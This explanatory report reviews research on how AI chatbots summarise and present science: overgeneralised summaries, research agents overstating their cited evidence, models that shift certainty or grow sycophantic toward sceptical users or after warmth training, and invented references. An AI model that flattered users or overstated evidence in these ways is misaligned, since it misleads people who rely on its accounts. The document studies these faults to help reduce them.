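The simplest measure of overgeneralisation is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised originals. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalised. When Llama 3.3 was given a plain request to summarise them, 89 of its summaries were generalised, so its score was 69. Peters and Chin-Yee also tried prompting the model to take a deep breath and work step by step and, in a separate prompt, not to introduce any inaccuracies.

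| Model | Plain request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The top three rows show the study's best-known result, that the worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the original texts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three versions of Claude did not. The opposite mistake, a summary narrower than its source, was rare.

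Across the models, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. They also suggest that training may explain the newer models' poor results, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

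GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also summarised the full articles, and their summaries were compared with those of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts write for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

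The paper's abstract and Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, both misread the odds ratio as "nearly five times as likely". If 40% of the human summaries were generalised, for example, the models' figure would be about 76%, which is less than twice as high.

### Is every generic an error?

Peters and Chin-Yee say that drawing a broader conclusion than a paper does is not always wrong, since science needs general statements and a patient wants to know what a result means now. They still counted broader conclusions as errors, without judging whether they were justified, because someone who asks for a summary of a text should get what is in the text.

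That is a reasonable standard for a summary, but the coding counts serious and trivial changes alike. In one example, a DeepSeek summary of a study of weight-loss surgery kept the population (adults with obesity), the comparison with people who had no surgery, and the cautious word "associated". It still counted as an overgeneralisation, mainly because "was" had become "is". The dulaglutide summary counted the same, although it left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the finding that the drug did not affect body mass index. So the 73% figure measures how often the wording broadened, and the share of summaries that would mislead a patient is probably lower. Turning findings into advice, arguably the most serious kind of overgeneralisation, was also the least common. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo did this in only 2.5% of its summaries of the 200 abstracts, while it turned specific statements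 into generics in 25.5%.

The choice of texts limits the result too. Only the older models summarised the general science abstracts, so the figures for ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek cover only medicine. *Journal Watch* is also a demanding comparison, because press officers and journalists have more reason to exaggerate than the experts who write it. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of scientific findings were stated more strongly by the time they reached the media. By the odds ratio, these models did worse than careful experts, but the result doesn't establish how they compare with an ordinary news story.

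Three prompts are also very few. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* quotes an outside commentator who thought more thorough work on the prompts might have improved or clarified the results. Later studies support this objection.

### Tests of newer models

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still overstate findings. Belem and colleagues tested whether models preserve the level of certainty when they rewrite a single sentence. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with its source and judged which sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the average of 129 human raters better than a typical rater's did, though the raters often disagreed with each other.

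When five small and medium-sized models were asked to rewrite scientific findings as newspaper copy, between 44% and 75% of their rewrites changed how certain the finding sounded. Real news sentences about the same findings did so 24% of the time, although their writers were not following the same instructions. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The rate of changes fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7, but the largest GPT-5.4 model did no better than the smallest.

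Simplifying radiology findings for patients went better, with changes in 12.5% to 27% of sentences. Repeated paraphrasing can add to the problem. Claude Haiku raised the certainty of a radiology sentence 20% of the time when it paraphrased it once, and 40% of the time after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output. Something similar could happen when a chatbot summarises a web page that another chatbot wrote.

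Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. An AI grader then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more meant that it materially overstated the evidence. On questions about AI research, the shares scoring 3 or more were:

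| System | Conclusions that overstated the evidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

These percentages may be too high, because a human who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the grader's scores of 3 or more. The ranking is still useful, because Utrecht University's press release advised people to use Claude for summaries, but here both Claude models did worse than both GPT models. Advice to choose a particular brand can go out of date within a year or so.

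Some conclusions had familiar faults, such as turning a result from one setting into a general rule or using phrases like "definitively proves". A third fault is specific to combining sources. One report claimed that three techniques together would keep a large AI model fast, when the evidence showed only that each could help separately.

### How laypeople, scientists and models read a generic

Overgeneralised wording does less harm if readers discount it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. The study used 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees (mostly in psychology and biomedicine), and 50 runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each person or run rated 18 one-sentence conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The conclusions were worded as generics, in the past tense,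 or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". On one five-point scale, participants and models rated how widely each conclusion applied, from only the people studied to all people.

Laypeople rated the generics as applying more widely than the relevant scientists did, by 0.32 points compared with psychologists and 0.48 compared with biomedical researchers. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 higher. On a separate credibility scale, ChatGPT-5's ratings were more than a point above laypeople's. These results fit the pattern of models using generics where scientists would be more careful, though they don't show that a model believes anything.

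The gap was wider for past-tense sentences. Scientists treated "reduced" as a much narrower claim than "reduces", but laypeople adjusted less, so laypeople were about 0.8 points above psychologists on these sentences. Changing "is effective" to "was effective" makes a sentence more accurate, but may not change what a lay reader takes from it.

The researchers also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose one, 64% picked "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% picked the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 26 of its 50 runs, partly because it was easy for non-experts to understand. Many people disliked "might", and one wrote that you wouldn't need a study to say that.

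Most of the laypeople had a bachelor's degree, and everyone read single sentences without context. Readers may also have given a sentence a high rating because it sounded broad, without believing it.

### Wording rules and prompts

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to the user's prompt telling the system to report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. Lay readers may miss the tense, so a rule should also require the system to name the people studied, the dose, the comparison and the time period. For example, readers are unlikely to take "was effective in adults with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks" as a claim about everyone.

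Prompts seem to work better when they specify the exact error to avoid. Belem and colleagues added instructions one at a time. Telling models to keep the meaning and not to invent content reduced the number of changes in certainty, but the remaining changes still tended towards overstatement. Adding an instruction to preserve certainty removed most of that tendency. With all three instructions, changes in certainty in the newspaper task fell from 64% to 42%.

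A model also needs access to the details. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, so they wrote mostly from short search extracts. The researchers then gave the models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both.

| Share of conclusions that overstated the evidence | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
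|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The reports with both were 30% to 40% longer. They tended to have the same main point, with softer wording and the missing conditions restored.

Some wording rules do harm. CLEF, a European research forum, runs a competition called SimpleText in which systems simplify medical reviews by Cochrane. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes the entry that scored highest at simplifying single sentences. Its prompt told Claude Sonnet 4 to delete confidence intervals and risk ratios but keep the numbers of studies and participants. In one example, the simplified text would keep the 7 studies and 105,839 participants but lose the figures showing that the risk was about a fifth as high and how uncertain that estimate was. Cochrane's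 own plain-language summaries often leave out such figures too, and the competition rewards the deletion because it scores systems by how closely their edits match human ones. A better rule would be to translate the numbers into plain language, as in the clot example.

### Less randomness

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0, the model always chooses the most likely word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommended the lower setting for important work. With newer models, however, Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20% compared with temperature 1, mostly towards overstatement.

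The studies measured different things on different models and tasks, so both results could be right. Developers should test the setting on their own system. Most users of chatbot apps cannot change the setting.

### Checking each sentence against its source

In another SimpleText task, systems compare a source with a machine-written simplification and flag the unfaithful sentences. The best team scored 0.82 and Condrey's team scored 0.81, on a scale where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. When systems also had to name the type of error, the best system was right 83% of the time.

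The five types are leaked instructions, content with no basis in the source, failed output, repetition, and extra material that is based on the source. None specifically covers a sentence that reuses the source's words but makes the claim broader, so a checker could score well here and still miss "was" becoming "is".

Scoring an answer claim by claim can catch more errors, but only if the checker looks for limits the answer leaves out as well as support for each claim. Singha Roy and colleagues gave models the evidence that their two agents had found and asked the models to revise their reports. Scores against experts' criteria for a good report rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. When the models revised without new material, their scores rose by 0.4 and 1.1 points.

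Looking up related research may help less. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that unsupported claims were the most common fault. Connecting the models to a database of medical research raised the main faithfulness scores by about 0.013, a statistically significant but very small gain.

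### Expert editing

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) used GPT-4o mini to simplify summaries of computer science papers. Readers from other scientific fields found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons, but the simplification sometimes changed the meaning. One paper used an "arbitrary threshold" to separate good translations from bad ones. The simplified version replaced this with "a chosen limit", which omits the authors' admission that they had no particular reason for choosing that threshold.

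Computer scientists then edited 47 of the simplified summaries, with instructions to preserve the strength and scope of each claim and to keep technical terms where accuracy needed them. In one summary, an editor changed "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon". The edited versions scored about one school grade harder on a standard readability formula. The study shows what experts would change, but Im and Färber did not test whether lay readers understood the edited versions better. Expert editing is too slow for live chat, though it could work for answers to questions that thousands of people ask.

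### Letting readers choose the level of detail

A reader who can ask for more detail doesn't need all of it at once. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people, mostly academics, a chatbot with a slider for five levels of complexity. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. They then tested five recent models on 98 scientific questions. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used more jargon at every step for 46% of questions and gave more information at every step for 33%. Answers nearly always got longer, so a reader who moves the slider up may get more words without more content.

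Adapting the text to the reader can make it less accurate. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that 50 lay readers understood health summaries somewhat better when they questioned a chatbot and then received a personalised version than when they read one written by experts. In a separate test, when the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a profile of the reader, the share of its claims that the source supported fell slightly, from 98% to 95%, and the share of its added explanations that a search of medical papers could confirm fell from 64% to 51%. Some of the unconfirmed explanations may be true, because the check used only five short passages. But a model has no source text to keep it accurate when it adds background for a particular reader.

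A slider could therefore keep the finding the same and change only the explanation and detail around it. In the clot example, every level would keep the hip and knee patients, the 35 and 18 in 1,000, and the range from 5 to 34. The simplest level might explain what a blood clot is, and the most detailed might give the doses and describe how the hospitals took part.

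## Presenting expert agreement and disagreement in proportion

A chatbot can report every study accurately and still give the wrong picture of what experts think, because the picture depends on how much weight each view gets. False balance presents a settled finding and its rejection as similarly credible, for example by giving one paragraph to climate scientists and an equally respectful one to people who deny that humans are warming the planet. The opposite error, false certainty, presents one side of an unresolved dispute as settled, as when a chatbot says that fluoridated water at 0.7 mg/L definitely lowers IQ, or that it definitely doesn't.

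Journalists were producing false balance long before chatbots existed, often because they felt a duty to hear both sides. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined coverage of global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes. A BMJ Group audit of chatbots' health answers also checked for false balance. But a rule against false balance can lead a system to overstate certainty, because the easiest way to avoid giving fringe views too much space is to leave out every minority view, including those that qualified people hold for good reasons.

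### Finding out how opinion divides

A chatbot has to identify the exact claim in question before it can say who counts as an expert. When a user asks whether scientists agree about climate change, the question covers several claims, and different people are experts on each. Climatologists can say how much of the warming people have caused. Glaciologists know more about how fast the ice sheets will melt, and economists about what a metre of sea-level rise would cost. A petition signed by thousands of people with science degrees is weak evidence about any of these claims if few of the signatories work on them.

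The AI system should then look for systematic reviews, in which researchers use a predefined method to search for every study on a question, and for surveys of the relevant specialists. A review shows what the published evidence supports, while a survey shows what experts believe, which may draw on unpublished information. If several reviews rest on the same few studies, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A survey's result depends on whom the researchers invited and who replied.

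A chatbot should say roughly how many experts hold each view and why they disagree. "Some experts disagree" could describe one dissenter or half of a field. "Most specialists think the effect is real, but a minority doubt it because the studies relied on people's memories" shows a lay user roughly how large the disagreement is and what it is about. If the chatbot can't find out how large the minority is, it should say so.

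An AI system can also help users by saying what evidence would settle a disagreement. For fluoride at 0.7 mg/L, this might be several large studies that measure children's total fluoride intake from birth and test the children years later. A user who knows this can judge whether the next news story helps settle the question.

### The IPCC's calibrated terms

The IPCC has a fixed vocabulary for expressing how sure its authors are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales.

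The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". To choose a level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but authors may give different levels to findings with the same ratings. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings instead of a confidence level. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't correspond to a percentage.

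The likelihood scale does use probabilities. Authors normally apply it only when their confidence is high or very high.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". "About as likely as not" means the probability is middling, and authors should not use it to mean that nobody knows. A chatbot could easily confuse the two meanings, since people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

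Authors may drop qualifiers when the evidence is overwhelming. In 2021 the IPCC stated that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air was less certain, so the same report gave a best estimate of 3 °C with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

The guidance note also covers how authors reach these judgements. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so it suggests that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts. It warns that readers may interpret the likelihood terms differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. A lay user is also unlikely to know that "likely" has a definition at all, so a chatbot should put the number into the sentence:

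> Climate scientists agree that people have warmed the planet, mainly by burning fossil fuels, and the UN's climate panel states this as fact. They are less sure how strongly the climate will respond in future. If the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, the panel's best estimate is about 3 °C of warming in the long run, with at least a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 2.5 and 4 °C. Much of the uncertainty is about how clouds will change. Longer satellite records of clouds would help narrow the range.

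### Do models know how sure the experts are?

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) took 300 sentences from the IPCC's sixth round of reports, removed the confidence label from each and asked models to restore it. There were four possible labels, from "low" to "very high", so random guessing would get 25% right.

| Who or what chose the labels | Correct |
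|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| A small model trained on other IPCC sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| OpenAI's o3, using a program it wrote | 40.7% |
| Three people without climate training | 36.2% |

Nearly all the models overestimated the experts' confidence, especially for statements the IPCC had labelled "low" or "medium". An explainer with that tendency would overstate certainty most on the claims where caution matters most.

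The result with web search may have come from simply finding the original sentence with its label attached, since the IPCC's reports are online and Lacombe and colleagues did not rule this out. Looking up the experts' own rating is a good thing for a chatbot to do, but it doesn't show that the model could rate a claim that no panel has assessed. o3 got its result with a program that only looked for words such as "suggest" and "very likely", so some labels can apparently be guessed from the wording, with no knowledge of the climate.

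Letting a model reason for longer did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated confidence by 6% on average with no reasoning, and by 21% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens (roughly 300 words). As the budget grew, its accuracy rose slightly, fell, then partly recovered. The test used 300 sentences, so each accuracy figure is uncertain by five or six percentage points either way, and the small early rise may be chance.

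All these models are more than a year old. The test also asked them to pick a label, which is easier to score than a chatbot's own wording, such as "scientists believe" or "scientists have shown". A model could choose the right label and still express too much certainty in its prose, as the earlier tests of paraphrasing suggest.

### Why counting papers misleads

If no panel has rated a claim, a developer might have the system count the papers for and against it, but such counts can be hard to interpret. In the best-known one, *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) classified 11,944 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans cause global warming. Abstracts endorsing the claim made up 97% of the rest, but only 33% of the total. The 97% figure is fairer, because scientists rarely restate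 what their colleagues already accept, just as few astronomy papers mention that the Earth goes round the Sun. But in another field, silence might mean that most researchers have no opinion, and a developer couldn't distinguish the two cases from the count alone.

Published papers are also an uneven sample of what researchers find, since positive results are more likely to be published. Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *CLINB*, saw the effects of this when they had a model draft the marking guides for a test of climate answers. Some drafts reproduced the overconfidence of the published literature until climate scientists corrected them.

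*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful method than a simple count to study research on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Some do so at much higher temperatures than the standard theory can explain, and physicists have argued about the reason since the 1980s. The researchers selected the most-cited tenth of papers from each year, out of 179,538 in total. GPT-5 mini then scored how strongly each selected paper supported nine possible mechanisms, from 0 to 5. Only 5,446 papers supported any of them.

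The raw totals favoured three mechanisms, but they partly reflected which materials physicists had studied most. Copper-based superconductors, called cuprates, dominate the literature, so an explanation that suits cuprates can look like the explanation for everything. When the researchers separated the materials, each had its own pattern of support. Cheap, indirect measurements also outnumbered the more decisive ones. To correct for this, they adjusted each paper's score *O* for a mechanism:

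*O*\* = *Z* × *O* × *C* × (average of e^(−0.05 × *age*))

Here *C* is the paper's number of citations, *age* is the number of years since each technique the paper used was introduced, and *Z* is a scaling constant. A 20-year-old technique counts 37% as much as a brand-new one, and a 60-year-old technique counts 5% as much.

For cuprates, for example, the adjustment shifted support towards charge density waves, which are regular ripples in how the electrons are spread out. The same papers can therefore yield a different "consensus" when the weights change, and these weights are open to question. The formula presumably discounts neutron scattering heavily because it dates from the middle of the twentieth century, yet Cheng and colleagues list it among the more decisive methods. Citation counts also include citations from critics. The adjustment even moved support away from the standard theory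 for simple metals such as lead, although physicists regard that theory as well established in them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this reveals new interpretations, but a chatbot that relied on the adjustment might report a dispute that few physicists would recognise.

The scores were fairly stable. In a check on 50 papers, rewording the prompt or the abstract made little difference to the ranking of mechanisms, and switching to another OpenAI model changed it most. But stability doesn't show that the scores are right. The researchers judged them by how well they fitted specialists' general understanding, without surveying physicists, and report that even they found it hard to agree completely. For a lay user, the most useful result of such work would be a plain account of which explanations are in contention for which materials, because a percentage for each would look more exact than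 it is.

### Knowing what not to read

Specialists ignore many of the papers in their field. Collins and colleagues argue that scientists learn what not to read through years of face-to-face contact with other experts. This skill is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it all down. A language model has never worked in a laboratory or talked informally with scientists at a conference, so on this view it can't tell fringe work from serious work as a specialist does, and its answers merely reflect whatever is most common online.

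They offer two informal tests in support. In one, they told a group of unnamed models that LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves, had found a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000, and asked for a write-up for a physics journal. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the waves from such a system would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. These are serious misses, but the prompt asked the models to write up the discovery, not to judge whether it was plausible.

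The main demonstration supports the argument less, because the altered ChatGPT failed only after the researchers told it to trust fringe papers. Ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10 out of 10 on every question. Several questions came from fringe theories, such as whether the fine structure constant follows from the best way to pack spheres, or from the golden ratio. GPT-5.1 answered that the first idea had no theoretical basis and that the second was a coincidence, and the physicists largely agreed. Mainstream physicists have probably written very little about sphere packing and the fine structure constant, so the model seems to have done more than repeat a published rebuttal.

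Questions on which serious researchers disagree are a harder test. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, had specialists in high-temperature superconductivity write 67 questions and grade six AI systems' answers without knowing which system had produced each one. One criterion was whether an answer gave several perspectives when the field was divided. The graders consistently found that the systems mixed up speculation with accepted consensus, as Collins and colleagues would predict. Systems that searched the web often cited popular articles and unreviewed papers. Some answers cited early evidence without mentioning later work that had overturned it.

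Google's NotebookLM, which worked from 1,726 papers drawn mostly from the reference lists of expert reviews, gave better-balanced answers than the systems that searched the web. The researchers had also instructed it to summarise the major points of view, which may explain part of the difference. It sometimes presented more competing views than the graders thought reasonable, so an instruction to be balanced can lead a system to include too many.

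Those systems date from December 2024, and Guo and colleagues describe their evaluation as out of date. In a somewhat newer climate test by Huebscher and colleagues, models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 answered real users' questions, 29% of which were about matters that scientists actively debate. The researchers judged that the best models often showed a PhD-level understanding, and results were broadly similar across question types. But the models had no web search, and between 10% and 25% of their references did not exist, so a user who wanted to check who held a minority view might have found nothing.

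Collins and colleagues may well be right about how human experts learn to dismiss fringe work, but their conclusion about models is too strong. Experts leave many traces of their judgement in writing, including what they cite and leave out, and a model can learn from these. Their argument is stronger for a topic so obscure that only its enthusiasts write about it. A web search for the name of such a theory may return only its supporters' pages, and the chatbot has to notice that no one else discusses it.

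### When the user voices doubt

People who ask about vaccines or the climate often reveal their own view in the question. A sycophantic model might respond to "I think this is overblown, but are humans warming the planet?" with false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The study collected 135,000 responses to questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Each question had a neutral version and versions in which the user expressed concern, mild scepticism or strong scepticism.

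An AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 3 for false balance, and every model's scores stayed close to zero however sceptical the user was. On climate, though, Llama's score for phrases that assert the consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Qwen's rose less and Mistral's hardly changed. An independent judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and picked the one to the sceptic as more assertive 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The shift is real, but much smaller than the near-tripling suggests.

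It is also not clear that an AI system should sound firmer when a user is sceptical. A sceptic may need more explanation, such as how scientists ruled out the sun as the cause of recent warming, but the evidence is the same whoever asks. If the user's doubt makes an answer sound more certain, that certainty no longer reflects the evidence alone.

The results also varied by topic. On vaccines, Llama used slightly less assertive language when it rebutted myths for a strongly sceptical user, while Qwen behaved much as it had on climate. Cheon then ran conversations on climate in which the user's doubts grew over five turns and ended in conspiracy theories. Llama became firmer in correcting myths but weaker in stating basic facts, so its average assertiveness barely changed. On a few items, it went from the most assertive score to the least. These conversations used a modest number of questions,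 so the sizes of the changes are rough.

Cheon also used a simple classifier to detect, from the models' internal activity, whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. It was right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady mainly because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt, and it did react once the pressure had built up over five turns. This explanation is plausible, but an experiment that altered Llama's internal activity to test for cause and effect was inconclusive.

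These models are old and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading chatbots are thought to have. Cheon leaves open whether larger or commercial models behave similarly. A developer can test a particular system by asking the same question in neutral, worried and doubtful wording, continuing each conversation for several turns, and comparing the claims in the answers. Other things about the user, such as their language or what the chatbot remembers about them, can also change the answers.

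### Friendly models and false beliefs

Many developers want their chatbots to sound warm, but training for warmth can make them more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in real chatbot conversations in a warmer tone while keeping the content the same, then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the results. They compared each model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

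On average, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

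Further tests suggest that the warmth was responsible. When three of the models were retrained on the same conversations with cold, blunt replies, they did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored lower on knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

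Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users stated false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that few real messages may combine a factual question with a false belief and an emotional disclosure. Their questions had clear right answers, so the study does not show how warmth affects the way a model presents genuine expert disagreement.

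They suggest training models on examples of disagreement that is both warm and honest, such as skilled therapists' replies, but have not tested this. Such a reply to a worried parent who has read that a vaccine causes autism might acknowledge how frightening that claim is and then say plainly that large studies have found no link.

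## Answering questions that turn on values

When someone asks a chatbot whether gun laws should be stricter, evidence can help answer part of the question, such as whether background checks reduce shootings. The rest is a value judgement about how to weigh preventing deaths against the right to own a gun. The designer has to decide how the chatbot should handle that judgement.

### Six policies

Declining to answer is the simplest policy. A refusal contains no slanted sentences, and the user can see at once that the model has declined, but learns nothing. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that refusing can also do harm, for example when members of a minority ask what their rights are. A model that refuses only one side's requests is biased overall, even if each refusal looks neutral. Some chatbots answer a related question instead.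 If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, the model might state the current share, but the user could take that as an endorsement.

A chatbot can also describe the dispute without taking a side. If asked about gun laws, it would explain the current law, the evidence on each proposal and what the main groups want, much as a Wikipedia article does. Such descriptions easily become bland. "Supporters cite safety and opponents cite freedom" is accurate, but most people who ask already know it.

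Arguing each side at its strongest gives the user more to think about. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted people to hear opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". For example, a gun owner would see the best case for restrictions as well as the best case against them. But the most persuasive argument isn't always the soundest, and lay users often can't tell the difference. A model may also write more convincingly for one side without the user noticing.

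Many disputes have more than two sides. In the gun debate, for example, some people want each state to set its own laws, and others want the police to enforce existing laws better. Under a policy called Overton pluralism, the chatbot covers every reasonable view. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.) But the answers get long, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable.

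The chatbot can instead reason from the user's values. If a user says that preventing suicides matters most, it can explain which gun laws seem to prevent them. This is often the most useful answer for someone making a decision, but it can become sycophantic. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views once a user has revealed a belief. Conditional wording should reduce this risk, because the chatbot can follow "if you care most about suicide, you might support this" with a similar sentence for someone with other priorities.

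Finally, the chatbot can give an opinion and label it as one. This is more honest than hiding the opinion in the choice of facts. But Fisher and colleagues cite research in which politically biased models influenced the decisions of even people who knew about the bias, so a label offers only weak protection against that influence. A popular chatbot would also give its opinion to far more people than any newspaper columnist.

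A designer can combine several of these policies. For someone about to vote on a gun law, a good answer might state the evidence, give the strongest argument for each side and explain which priorities would favour each choice.

### Counting the views in an answer

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined Overton pluralism for language models. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The Overton window for a question is the set of its reasonable answers, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if it includes all of them.

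They distinguish this from steerable pluralism, in which a model can faithfully adopt a given perspective, and distributional pluralism, in which it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep the streets as they are. An Overton-pluralistic model would mention all three views in one response. A steerable model could answer as someone who prioritizes access for people with limited mobility would. A distributional model would recommend a broad expansion half the time. This is useful for simulating a survey but bad for a user who asks once and gets one of the three views by chance.

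The definition of "reasonable" also allows popular falsehoods, since much of the population may believe something the evidence contradicts. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition into a test. For each question, they calculated

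coverage = (views in *W*(*x*) that the response represents) / (all views in *W*(*x*)).

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions about values. Each participant answered three in their own words, rated how well responses from eight models represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A response counted as covering a group's view if the group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

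The researchers found six views on gun control. A response that represented only the demand for stricter laws, held by 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by 5%, would score 0.33 because it covers two of the six. They also calculated a version of the score that weights each view by how many people hold it, which would give the same response about 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score. Even combining the best responses from all of them would have covered only 0.69 of the views. These low scores don't necessarily mean that the responses left out most views, because people who share a view may disagree about whether a response represents it. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models fell below 0.52, the score for satisfying only the largest group on every question. The newest models tested came out in early 2025, so current ones may do better.

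Covering many views is different from seeming neutral. An earlier study of political slant tested seven of the same models and shared 15 questions with this one. Among those seven, models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality, though chance could easily produce a correlation of that size with so few models. The two could still conflict, since a vague, centrist answer may offend nobody while leaving out most of what people think.

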